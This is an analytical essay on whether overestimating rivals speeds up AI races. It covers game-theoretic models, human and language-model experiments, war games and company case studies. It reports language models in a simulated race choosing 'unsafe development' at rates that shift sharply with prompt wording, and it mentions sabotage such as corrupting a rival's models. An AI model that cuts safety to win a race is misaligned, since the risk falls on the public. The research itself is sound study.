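In *Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, Goel, Yan and Zeidel (2025) calculate the effect for a simple contest. Two players spend money in two stages to win a prize worth 1. Whoever spends more in total wins, but neither gets any money back. Suppose one player spends 0.2 in the first stage, the other spends nothing, and both know this. In equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone, the follower gives up with 20% probability. If the leader spends 0.6 instead, the probability is 60%.

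Their formulas also give each player's average spending in the second stage. With a lead of 0.2, the follower spends 0.48 and the leader 0.32. With a lead of 0.6, the follower spends 0.32 and the leader only 0.08. If players spend according to the lead they believe exists, overestimating a rival can slow a follower down and speed a leader up. A follower who is 0.2 behind but thinks it is 0.6 behind spends a third less than it should. A leader who is 0.6 ahead but thinks it is 0.2 ahead spends four times as much as it should.

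People in the laboratory were less easily discouraged than this theory predicts, but there is evidence of discouragement in professional darts. Brox and Goller (2024), in *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, studied 4,776 matches between 2010 and 2020. Darts suits the question because the draw pairs many stronger and weaker players at random, and players can't interfere with each other's throws. Weaker players performed worse as the skill gap grew, even when the gap was moderate. Stronger players performed slightly better, although standard theory predicts that a comfortable favourite will relax. One explanation is that favourites choke under pressure in close matches. The results support the discouragement effect in general, but they can't show how large it would be in AI, because darts players can't hire more staff or skip safety tests.

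Early economic models of research races also found that firms compete hardest when the race is close, according to *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016). But its literature review also suggests that a leader's success might encourage a follower, because if nobody knows how hard a problem is, one firm's success is evidence that others can solve it too. OpenAI's o1 may have encouraged DeepSeek in this way. An exaggerated report of success could have the same effect, at least until the follower tried to repeat the result.

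Overestimation speeds up a race mainly when it makes the rivals look close. An American official who wrongly thinks that China is two months behind has a reason to hurry, but a Chinese official who wrongly thinks that the United States is three years ahead may spend money on something else. An overestimate can also make the leading country think it is behind, as happened to the United States during the missile gap scare of the late 1950s. Whether that country speeds up or gives up depends on how far behind it thinks it is and whether it could accept losing.

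### When a follower gambles

A follower that can't bear to lose may take a desperate risk instead of giving up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, or deploy what it has. Deploying a more powerful version brings a better chance of winning at once but a higher risk of a disaster that harms both states. A state that reaches the highest of three levels of knowledge can deploy safely, so a state that expects to get there first has good reason to wait.

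Whether the follower waits or deploys early depends on its enmity and on how well its current technology works. If it can tolerate losing, or its technology has little chance of winning, it waits. Catching up then makes the race more dangerous, because both states may deploy. If it hates losing and its technology might win, it deploys early. Catching up then makes the race safer, because the follower can achieve the same performance at less risk. Stafford and colleagues compare the follower to a runner. A runner level with the leader can hope to win fairly and one far behind gives up, but one in between may be able to win only by cutting a corner.

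A simplified version of the model shows why a follower might gamble. Suppose that deploying now gives it a 39% chance of winning, an 11% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of leaving the race unchanged. Its loss is 0 if it wins, 1 if there is a disaster and 0.3, its enmity, if it loses the race. If the follower is certain to lose the race by waiting, its expected loss from waiting is 0.3. Its expected loss from deploying is 0.11 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.26, so it deploys. If it would have an even chance of winning by waiting, its expected loss from waiting is only 0.15. Its expected loss from deploying is then 0.11 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.15, or about 0.19, so it waits.

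In the paper, each state knows how much the other has learned. But if a follower has an even chance of winning but overestimates the leader and expects certain defeat, it will gamble when it should have waited. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also reports that participants who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often. The same overestimate can therefore make one follower give up and another gamble. A follower is more likely to gamble if it has something it can deploy immediately that might still win.

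The leader may also take more risks if it expects the follower to take risks, because deploying first can end the race before the follower causes a disaster. A leader that overestimates what the follower could deploy may therefore deploy its own system too early.

Stafford and colleagues liken this to the incentive for a preventive attack. A government might actually attack or sabotage a rival it fears instead of trying to outrun it, for example by damaging the rival's data centres or corrupting its models. Sabotage might slow the race down, but it could also provoke retaliation or war. Overestimating a rival makes sabotage more tempting if the rival seems about to gain a permanent lead, but less tempting if it seems strong enough to hit back hard.

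### Joining a race because others are running

Developers may also race because they expect someone else to build the technology anyway. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When there are more companies, each spends a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. If there are enough companies, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would harm a company whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

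As a made-up example, suppose AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, in which every company would lose 100. If it goes well, the company that built it gains 10 and the others gain nothing. Even a company certain to win the race should expect to lose 12, because 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. But if three rivals are going to build AGI anyway, a company that stays out expects to lose 20. If it joins and has a one in four chance of winning, it expects to lose 18. Joining is slightly better, as long as a fourth competitor adds little to the risk of catastrophe.

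If none of the three rivals could build AGI, the company would lose nothing by staying out. A company that overestimates its rivals may therefore start a race it would have preferred to avoid. If all four companies overestimate one another, they could end up in a race that none would have started had they known the truth.

In the model, when a company credibly commits to slower, safer development, its competitors slow down too. By the same reasoning, a company that looks faster than it is gives its competitors a reason to spend less on safety. Giving every company in the model more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer when there are few companies and more dangerous when there are many. A government that responds to an exaggerated foreign threat by funding its own developers could therefore reduce the danger or add to it.

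### How errors feed on each other

If two rivals overestimate each other, each responds to the other's response, and the effect of the original error grows. The standard way to calculate this comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist who began writing equations about the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, explains that a country's arms grow in response to its rival's arms and to a fixed grievance, but the burden of its existing arms holds them back. In symbols, where x is one country's arms and y is its rival's,

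change in x = ky − ax + g.

The rival has a matching equation. The number *k* measures how strongly a country reacts to its rival, *a* measures the burden of the country's own arms, and *g* is the grievance.

The same equations can describe research effort. Suppose that k is 0.6, and that a and g are both 1. Each side responds to the effort it thinks its rival is making, so it stops adjusting when

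effort = 1 + 0.6 × perceived rival effort.

If both sides judge each other's effort correctly, they settle at an effort of 2.5, because 1 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 2.5. If each overestimates the other's effort by 25%, they settle at 4. Starting from 2.5 and adjusting in rounds, each side first sees the other's effort as 3.1 and raises its own to 2.9. Both then rise to 3.2, then 3.4, and continue in smaller steps towards 4.

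| How each side misjudges the other's effort | Effort at which both settle |
|---|---|
| 25% too low | 1.8 |
| Correct | 2.5 |
| 25% too high | 4 |
| 50% too high | 10 |
| 67% too high or more | No resting point |

Once the overestimate reaches about 67%, each side matches or exceeds any increase by its rival, so effort rises until money, chips or people run out. Overestimation also changes effort more than underestimation does here, with a 25% overestimate adding 1.5 units and a 25% underestimate removing 0.7.

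The process continues even if one side judges the other correctly. If only one side overestimates its rival, by 25%, the mistaken side settles at 3.2 and the other rises from 2.5 to 2.9. Because that rise is real, the mistaken side may take it as proof that its estimate was right.

Acting on old information can also destabilise a race. In *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, Faria and Martynyuk (2026) added a delay between an action and the response to allow time for intelligence work, political debate and building factories. They proved that even a race with a resting point becomes unstable if the delay is too long, because the two sides keep responding to conditions that have changed. By their formula, overestimation shortens the longest delay at which a race stays stable, but a 25% error in the example above shortens it by only about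 9%.

Such precise figures can make the theory seem better supported than it is. Smith concludes that there is only limited evidence that countries follow stable equations of this kind. Military spending by India and Pakistan seemed to fit from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both acquired nuclear weapons. Richardson himself said the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The reaction rule also assumes that a stronger rival always prompts more effort, so it leaves out the possibility that one side becomes discouraged and gives up, which would end the spiral.

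### Would developers race anyway?

Even a country that judges its rival's AI capabilities perfectly may be right to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind" (quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*). According to a RAND report on lasting economic advantage, if a leader uses its AI widely and reinvests the gains in better AI, its lead could keep growing until rivals cannot catch up.

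A race does not require anyone to overestimate a rival. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes two equal countries that have the same information and agree about the benefits and risks. They are still more likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks. The report cites estimates that AI could be worth $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year, which may be enough to tempt a developer to accelerate even without a serious rival. Smith similarly points out that two countries can build up arms steadily for domestic reasons and look as if they are reacting to each other.

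In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, so correcting its view of the rival wouldn't make it stop. But an AI race may not be a prisoner's dilemma if the technology is dangerous enough. Suppose a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. If the chance of disaster is above 10%, a country is better off not building AGI as long as nobody else does. Its decision then depends on whether it thinks its rival can and will build AGI. Overestimating the rival's ability could be enough to make the country race, but so could misjudging the rival's intentions.

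A leader that is right to race still has to decide how much safety to give up. Take the Armstrong model with an enmity of 1, which means the leader considers losing as bad as a disaster. Suppose the leader doesn't know whether the gap is 0.2 or 0.6, but the follower does. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, it is certain to win, but its AI has only a 20% chance of working. If it chooses 0.6, it wins only if the gap is 0.6, but its AI then has a 60% chance of working. The leader should therefore cut safety to 0.2 only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the rival is close. Preparing for the strongest possible rival isn't always the cautious choice, because it makes the leader's own AI more dangerous.

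Large prizes and eager investors don't make overestimation harmless either. In the reaction rule, they would raise the first number, the effort a developer would make without a rival. If that number is 2 instead of 1, both sides settle at 5 when they judge correctly and at 8 when each overestimates the other by 25%, so the error adds 3 units of effort instead of 1.5. The objection is much stronger if developers hardly react to one another. If the first number is 1 and they add only 0.1 units of effort for each unit they perceive in a rival, instead of 0.6, the same error raises effort from 1.11 to 1.14, and correcting it would make almost no difference.

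## Do developers and governments speed up when a rival seems close?

The race models describe what a calculating team would do, but people may behave differently when a rival pulls ahead. Researchers have studied this with paid volunteers, language models and role-playing games. Real cases are more relevant but harder to interpret, because companies rarely explain why they acted when they did.

### A race between volunteers

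The most relevant experiment is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026. The researchers recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The volunteers played in pairs, each running a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

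A safe choice moved the company forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. Unsafe development also earned more in each round, whatever the rival did:

| Player's choice | Earnings if the rival is safe | Earnings if the rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

These amounts were small compared with the prize of 100 units, worth £2, for whoever was ahead at the end. Players who tied got 50 each. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything, including the earnings from each round. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers faced no risk of a setback.

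The rules made it tempting to be slightly less safe than the rival. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who are always safe tie and earn 59 units each, while two who are always unsafe tie and can expect only about 7 each. A player who is unsafe once, against a rival who never is, wins the whole prize with a 10% risk of a setback and can expect about 99 units.

After the first round, volunteers chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that volunteers would choose unsafe development less often at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. To measure general attitude to risk, they had each volunteer first pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. They expected this attitude to matter,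 but the choice of gamble did not significantly predict how often volunteers were unsafe in the race.

The rival's behaviour was a better predictor of whether a player would make an unsafe choice. The odds were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one.

The effect of being behind was less clear than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the researchers excluded players' first moves. Among players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, a larger lead was associated with slightly more unsafe choices. Unsafe choices also put players ahead, so it is hard to tell whether players' positions influenced their choices or resulted from them. The researchers examined these patterns only after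 the data had failed to support their original predictions, and they warn against treating the patterns as proof of cause and effect.

The game also put all the risk on the winner. A serious AI accident could hurt the loser and everyone else. This might make real developers more careful than the volunteers, or less careful if they expect others to suffer most of the harm.

### The same race between language models

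In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same race. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 made unsafe choices 33% of the time, and the human volunteers did so 56% of the time. The volunteers differed far more from one another than separate runs of the same model did.

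The rival's last move best predicted Claude Sonnet 5's choices, as it did people's, while the gap between the companies best predicted GPT-5-nano's. In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the prompt gave its company a risk-seeking executive, the order reversed, to 50% when it was last and 63% when it was leading. Pham and colleagues suspect this reversal arose because a company that often chooses unsafe development is more likely to be leading. GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe development about 85% of the time in every position unless the prompt described the executive's attitude to risk.

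These descriptions had a much larger effect than position. Changing the description of the executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that let an AI agent help set its pace could get very different advice by rewording the agent's instructions.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers ran their main comprehension test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time. Larger models may do better, but they could still make sensible-looking moves without keeping track of who is ahead.

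Neither experiment tests what happens when a player misjudges a rival, because players could see the rival's true progress and last move, whereas real developers have to guess. The experiments test only whether players take more risks when a rival really is ahead or reckless, which is just part of the claim that overestimation makes races more dangerous. To test the rest, researchers would have to hide the score, give some players an exaggerated report of the rival's progress and others an accurate one, and compare their choices. Players might discount a report they couldn't check, or they might fear the worst and react more strongly than they would to a true score.

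### Role-playing with secret research

In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, four teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose their actions without seeing what the others have chosen, and they can keep research hidden. A facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024.

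Secrecy led to spying and deception. Teams hacked one another to steal research, and in most games some team broke a public promise in private, for example by signing a treaty against advancing AI and then continuing in secret. Some players discovered only near the end that a rival had stolen their work. Even when all research was public, though, the companies almost always raced.

In quite a few games, the team in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing the most advanced kind of AI. The attackers had learned about the leader's work from public research or by spying, so they may well have judged it correctly. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy such a system the option to delay it for safety. No team accepted, even though many players already knew about the risks of AI.

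The game suggests ways a race could go wrong, but it can't show how likely they are. The three facilitators had helped design the game, deliberately making companies race ahead unless governments acted early. They completed their standard report form for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory and on reports to clients for the rest. They also give no count of how often teams overestimated one another. Their experience persuaded them that anyone who follows real AI companies only through public information probably has a flawed picture.

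### OpenAI and the Navier–Stokes rumour

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, each of which carries a $1 million prize, asks whether the speed of an initially smooth flow can grow without limit. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had proved that it can, and was unusually specific about why and when it started the work.

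According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its researchers heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, so they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. The Navier–Stokes proof was ready on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first AI agents started, and the group that found it had about 10,000 agents working at once. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) put the cost in the millions of dollars. Altman said the rumours were about Anthropic's models and explained, "We were curious if ours could do it too."

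OpenAI had overestimated what its rivals had achieved. The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. OpenAI thought they had solved Navier–Stokes, but when it contacted them after checking its own proof, it learned that they had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which ignore a fluid's internal friction. It is less clear that OpenAI overestimated Anthropic's AI, because a model may be able to solve a problem that nobody has yet used it to solve.

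This is good evidence that news of a rival can prompt quick action, since OpenAI itself gives the rumours as a reason. But OpenAI also cites a sudden improvement in the new model, which had been in training since 28 August. It might have tried such a model on famous problems within weeks even without the rumours.

Buckmaster gave Scientific American a different account, in which OpenAI apparently already had a team working on Navier–Stokes. He alleges that the rumours led it to concentrate on forcing, the approach he and Alpöge were using, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied the allegations about the proof's origins and said that its model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means. If Buckmaster is right, the rumours redirected an existing project rather than starting a new one, but in both accounts OpenAI was responding to a rival.

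OpenAI's response did not clearly make AI development faster or less safe. The company used a model it was already training, and says it kept its usual monitoring and isolation. But it also used computing power that could have gone to other work, possibly safety research.

### Responses to DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and technology shares fell sharply a week later. Altman then promised to bring releases forward. The obvious candidate was o3-mini, which OpenAI launched on 31 January, as it had scheduled in December. BGR reported that on 17 January, three days before R1's release, Altman thanked the outside researchers who had tested o3-mini for safety, said the model was final and expected to release it in about two weeks. R1 therefore can't have shortened that round of safety testing.

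R1 may have influenced how much access OpenAI gave users to o3-mini. Altman announced on 23 January that free users would get the new model, and three days later that ChatGPT Plus subscribers would get 100 queries a day. BGR points out that the second announcement came a day before the market fell, but R1 had been available for nearly a week by then, so OpenAI could have been responding to R1's release.

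According to the technology journalist Pastor, Altman later admitted that OpenAI's lead had shrunk and that it might have been on "the wrong side of history" by keeping its models closed. By that spring OpenAI was planning an open model, though an expert quoted by Fortune (2025) did not see the plan as a big reaction to DeepSeek. Even if it was, releasing an open model would not show that OpenAI was building its next model faster.

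Meta reacted more visibly. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Meta is reportedly scrambling ‘war rooms’ of engineers*, reported that it had set up four "war rooms" within a week of R1's release. Two of the teams studied how DeepSeek trained and ran its models so cheaply, a third investigated its training data, and the fourth looked for ways to restructure Meta's models. The Decoder added that Meta's executives feared their next Llama model would not match DeepSeek's. They may have been right, since that model was Llama 4, and LeCun later said its benchmark results were fudged. Meta also had something to learn from DeepSeek, because its largest Llama 3 model had needed about eleven times as much computing time to train as DeepSeek's V3.

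Meta was going to spend more in 2025 even without DeepSeek's R1, though R1 might have affected the exact figure. In autumn 2024, Meta told investors that its spending, which could reach $40 billion that year, would probably rise significantly in 2025, according to Fortune (2024). When Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, announced plans on 24 January 2025 to invest $60 billion that year, The Decoder presented the expansion as Meta's answer to DeepSeek.

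President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry, but Stargate, his administration's biggest AI announcement that month, was not a response to it. Trump announced this huge private investment in data centres in the week of R1's release, before the shares fell, and companies could hardly have arranged a project of that size in a few days. The congressional commission's call for a crash AGI programme also came two months before R1. R1 may have helped officials argue for policies they already favoured.

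### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic once promised to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that stopping alone while less careful competitors continued would not make the world safer. Companies in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reason similarly, joining a dangerous race because they expect others to race anyway.

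Anthropic's decision clearly depended on what it believed about its rivals, but mainly on whether they would stop rather than how capable their models were. Several American companies had models of similar strength, so Anthropic could have judged their capabilities correctly and still made the same decision. An overestimate would matter more if its rivals were so far behind that Anthropic could pause for a long time without being overtaken.

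It is also hard to say how much faster Anthropic moved as a result. A promise to pause slows a company down only if the conditions for pausing arise and the company keeps the promise. If Anthropic's safety measures would have been adequate under the old policy, dropping the promise did not immediately speed it up. Dropping it may still have changed other companies' expectations, because they could no longer count on Anthropic to pause.

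### How to tell whether a rival caused a speed-up

Companies release models so often that a release soon after a rival's announcement may be a coincidence. Suppose a company has four rivals that each release something notable every six weeks, on unrelated schedules. After the company makes an announcement, each rival has a one in three chance of releasing something within two weeks, and the chance that at least one of them does is about 80%. Someone who looks for a response after every big announcement will therefore usually find a release that looks like one, even if no company is reacting to its rivals.

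*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) recommends two checks. The first is to compare an action's timing with the company's earlier plans for computing and releases, as with o3-mini and Meta's spending. The second is to separate faster research from defensive measures. For example, OpenAI gave more security specialists access to its models a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but this expanded a programme OpenAI had begun two months earlier.

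A company might bring a release forward by finishing the research sooner, cutting testing time or launching a finished model ahead of its marketing schedule. Only the first speeds up development, and cutting testing is the most obvious danger to safety. A company could also speed up development without changing any public date, by moving staff or chips to its next model.

Public statements are weak evidence of whether a rival made a company speed up, because companies have reasons to misdescribe their motives. A company may reassure investors by presenting a planned release as a bold reply to a competitor, or answer accusations of recklessness by insisting that it had planned a rushed release all along. OpenAI's account of Navier–Stokes is more convincing than most because admitting that it had acted on a rumour about other people's work did not make it look better.

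The best evidence would be a company's internal schedules and testing plans from before and after a rival's announcement, together with records of what its leaders then believed about the rival. Historians eventually got similar records for the missile gap, and could use them to ask whether leaders had overestimated the rival and whether a correct estimate would have changed their decision. For AI companies, outsiders mostly have announcements, leaks and securities filings, which are seldom enough to answer either question.

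### When a feared rival did not cause a speed-up

Meta is a partial example, since it changed what some of its engineers worked on after DeepSeek released R1 but kept its budget. R1 could have led Meta to spend less, because DeepSeek's low costs gave investors a reason to question whether Meta needed so many chips. At the end of January, Oreskovic (2025) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg* that Zuckerberg still saw heavy investment as "a strategic advantage over time". According to The Stack, he told analysts that it was "probably too early" to have a strong opinion about what DeepSeek meant for spending.

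Cases where fear of a rival made a developer more careful are harder to find. In the volunteers' race, players became more likely to switch to safe development after a rival chose safely, so restraint could spread as well as risk-taking. But they were responding to the rival's caution, not its strength. Some Intelligence Rising teams agreed to pause before building the most advanced AI, which often prevented a catastrophe, though the facilitators thought such caution might be less realistic.

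In the Navier–Stokes episode, OpenAI finished its proof while it still believed that Buckmaster and Alpöge had one too. It offered to publish at the same time as them and acknowledge that they had been first. Its belief in a strong rival had helped start the rush for a proof, but then gave it a reason to cooperate on the announcement.

Other cases of restraint may never become public. If a company abandons a project because it thinks a competitor is too far ahead, it has little reason to tell anyone, and outsiders would probably attribute the decision to cost or a change of strategy. The discouragement effect could therefore be common in AI without leaving much evidence.

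## Is a race safer when rivals know each other's true capabilities?

Showing developers each other's true capabilities could correct the false estimates that can make them hurry. But some race models suggest that it could also make a race more dangerous, because rivals who discover that they are almost level have the most to gain from cutting corners on safety. In other models, developers can only slow down together if they can see each other's progress.

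### Three amounts of information

Armstrong and colleagues examined the effect of information in their model, where a team's score is its capability minus its safety level and the highest score wins. Each team's capability is a random value between 0 and a maximum, μ, with all values equally likely. When μ is large, teams differ widely in capability, so skimping on safety gains a team relatively little.

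The paper compares three conditions. With no information, a team doesn't know anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this resembles AI research, where people know their staff and budget but not how hard the problem is. With private information, a team knows only its own capability. With public information, it knows everyone's.

When there are two teams, the winner's safety level in equilibrium is as follows, up to a maximum of 1:

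| Information | Winner's safety level |
|---|---|
| None | μ ÷ (2 × enmity) |
| Private | winner's capability ÷ (1 + enmity) |
| Public | capability gap ÷ enmity |

Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might have gives the chance of disaster. The ranking of private and public information changes between these two cases:

| Case | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
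| μ = 2, enmity = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 0.5, enmity = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Both cases are safest with no information. In the first case, a team that cuts its safety level from 1 to 0.99 raises its chance of winning from 50% to 50.5%, but a win now carries a 1% risk of disaster, so on average the team gains nothing. A team that knows it is weak, or that its rival is close, has a stronger reason to cut safety.

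Public information is the most dangerous condition in the first case because two strong teams can learn that they are close. Suppose their capabilities are 1.8 and 1.7. With private information, the better team knows that it is strong and chooses a safety level of 0.9. With public information, it sees that its lead is only 0.1 and cuts its safety to 0.1. Public information helps when the teams are weak but far apart. If their capabilities are 1.0 and 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.5 with private information and 0.8 with public information.

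These effects would cancel out on average if a leader could turn all of its lead into safety. But in a quarter of the races in the first case, the gap is larger than 1, and a team can't be more than completely safe. The rest of the lead adds no safety, which is why the public risk is 42% instead of 33%.

In the second case, the gap can never be larger than the enmity, so no lead is wasted. Low enmity also improves safety more when the teams know the gap. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level can be twice the gap without tempting the follower to overtake.

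With private information, neither team knows whether it is behind, and their scores are close together. A team with a capability of 0.30 chooses a safety level of 0.20, so it scores 0.10. A team with a capability of 0.33 chooses 0.22 and scores 0.11. The weaker team could therefore overtake a rival that is 0.03 more capable by cutting its safety by just over 0.01, and this temptation keeps everyone's safety low. By the model's formulas, public information is safer than private information whenever the enmity is below 1 and μ is no larger than the enmity.

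As teams' abilities become more varied, private information becomes much safer than public information. With an enmity of 1 and a μ of 10, the risk is 1.3% with private information and 9.7% with public information. Doubling μ to 20 divides the private risk by four, to 0.3%, but only halves the public risk, to 4.9%. With private information, a winner takes large risks only if it is weak, which requires both teams to be weak, whereas with public information the teams only need to be close in ability.

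The number of teams also affects the risk. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, going from two teams to five raises the risk under public information from 10% to 22%, because the best two teams are more likely to be close in capability. It lowers the risk under private information from 3% to 1.3%, because the best of five teams is seldom weak.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams should share information when capability (μ) and enmity are both low and keep it private when either is high, though they accept that secrecy makes it harder to build trust. This advice is hard to apply to AI because nobody has measured μ or enmity for OpenAI and Anthropic, or for the United States and China.

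### What if a small lead doesn't guarantee victory?

In the Armstrong model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. A 2018 blog post, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, calls this a "cliff" in the payoffs. A team just behind the leader can go from certain defeat to certain victory by giving up a tiny amount of safety, so doing so is always in its interest. The leader has to allow for this, so teams that know they are nearly level take almost no precautions.

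The post describes what happens if a little more effort only makes victory a little more likely. A developer should then move resources away from safety only if

relative fall in the chance that its AI is safe ÷ relative rise in its chance of winning < relative loss if the rival wins.

For example, suppose a developer can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 51% (a relative rise of 2%) by lowering the chance that its AI is safe from 80% to 79.2% (a relative fall of 1%). The ratio of the fall to the rise is one half, so the developer should accept this trade only if it expects a rival's victory to be worth less than about half as much as its own.

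A reader of the post added that real cliffs are rare, because nobody knows who will win and a company that comes second can still earn a lot. Another reader thought the main danger was that, even without a cliff, developers would have a reason to favour capability over safety at every step if each slightly stronger model brought in more money and staff.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, replace the cliff with a contest function, a formula that converts a lead into a chance of winning:

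chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × lead)).

The lead is the difference between the two teams' scores, e is the constant of about 2.718, and m is decisiveness. If decisiveness is 0, each team has an even chance whatever it does. A lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning when decisiveness is 6, an 88% chance when it is 20, and near certainty when it is 100.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that revealing capabilities has two opposite effects. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, because the follower has little hope and the leader has room to be careful. Rivals who learn that they are close cut safety to get ahead. The second effect depends heavily on decisiveness. If two tied teams know that they are tied, the contest function implies that each chooses a safety level of

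2 ÷ (decisiveness × enmity),

again up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9, they are completely safe at a decisiveness of 2, choose 0.37 at 6 and 0.11 at 20, and approach the Armstrong model's answer of 0 as decisiveness keeps growing. When luck plays a large part, cutting corners adds danger without adding much chance of winning.

With private information, safety improves more slowly as decisiveness falls. Much of the risk comes from teams that know they are weak but can't tell whether they are in a close race, where luck matters most. Public information is therefore safer at moderate decisiveness and more dangerous at high decisiveness.

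Emery-Xu and colleagues put the crossover at a decisiveness of about 6 when μ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9. The average gap between the two teams is then 0.48, and a leader with that gap would win 95% of the time if both teams were equally careful. So public information is safer in their example unless ability already largely decides the race. But the crossover depends on the values they chose. The Armstrong formulas, which assume unlimited decisiveness, give about 49% for both private and public information at the same values. With a larger μ, public information would be more dangerous than private information at unlimited decisiveness.

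Having no information is still at least as safe as having private information at every level of decisiveness. This result has little practical use because a developer can hardly avoid learning something about its own models.

The paper also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. A losing team may also run dangerous tests, so each team bears only part of the harm from its own carelessness. If the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's and enmity is 0.9, teams with no information choose a safety level up to 45% lower than when only the winner's matter. The loser's influence makes the race more dangerous in all three conditions.

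### How decisive is the AI race?

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when a technology is new and high when developers know which steps will work. Their main example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take, and they spent far more on it and worried less about safety. The example fits the theory, but the United States had entered the war by then, which would have had a similar effect.

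AI in 2026 partly fits both descriptions. American companies kept overtaking one another, so a lead in one round of releases did not decide the race. But developers also expected more computing power and better training to keep producing stronger models, and Emery-Xu and colleagues associate such predictable progress with high decisiveness. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, a small lead could decide the race, and public information about capabilities would become more dangerous just as the stakes rose.

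In a plain-language summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager argue that AI companies' behaviour contradicts the Armstrong model, because leading laboratories regularly published their results and still invested heavily in safety. This evidence has since weakened, as OpenAI's secrecy about o1 shows. In the 2023 paper, they also warned against hype about rapid progress because experts thought human-level AI was decades away. AI has since advanced too quickly for that to be a good reason to assume low decisiveness. In the summary, they advise readers not to rely too much on any single model, including their own.

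### Being uncertain and being wrong

None of these models includes a team that overestimates its rival. With private information, a team knows only how likely each possible level of its rival's capability is, so its estimates are uncertain but correct on average. A team that overestimates its rival makes estimates that are too high on average, and it may be very sure of them.

Emery-Xu and colleagues mention in their introduction that overestimating a rival can lead to too much investment in capability, but they don't model this effect. They use the missile gap to illustrate private information, although American officials in the late 1950s were mistaken about Soviet missiles as well as uncertain. Comparing private with public information can't show what would have happened if those officials had learned the truth, because the comparison assumes their estimates were right on average.

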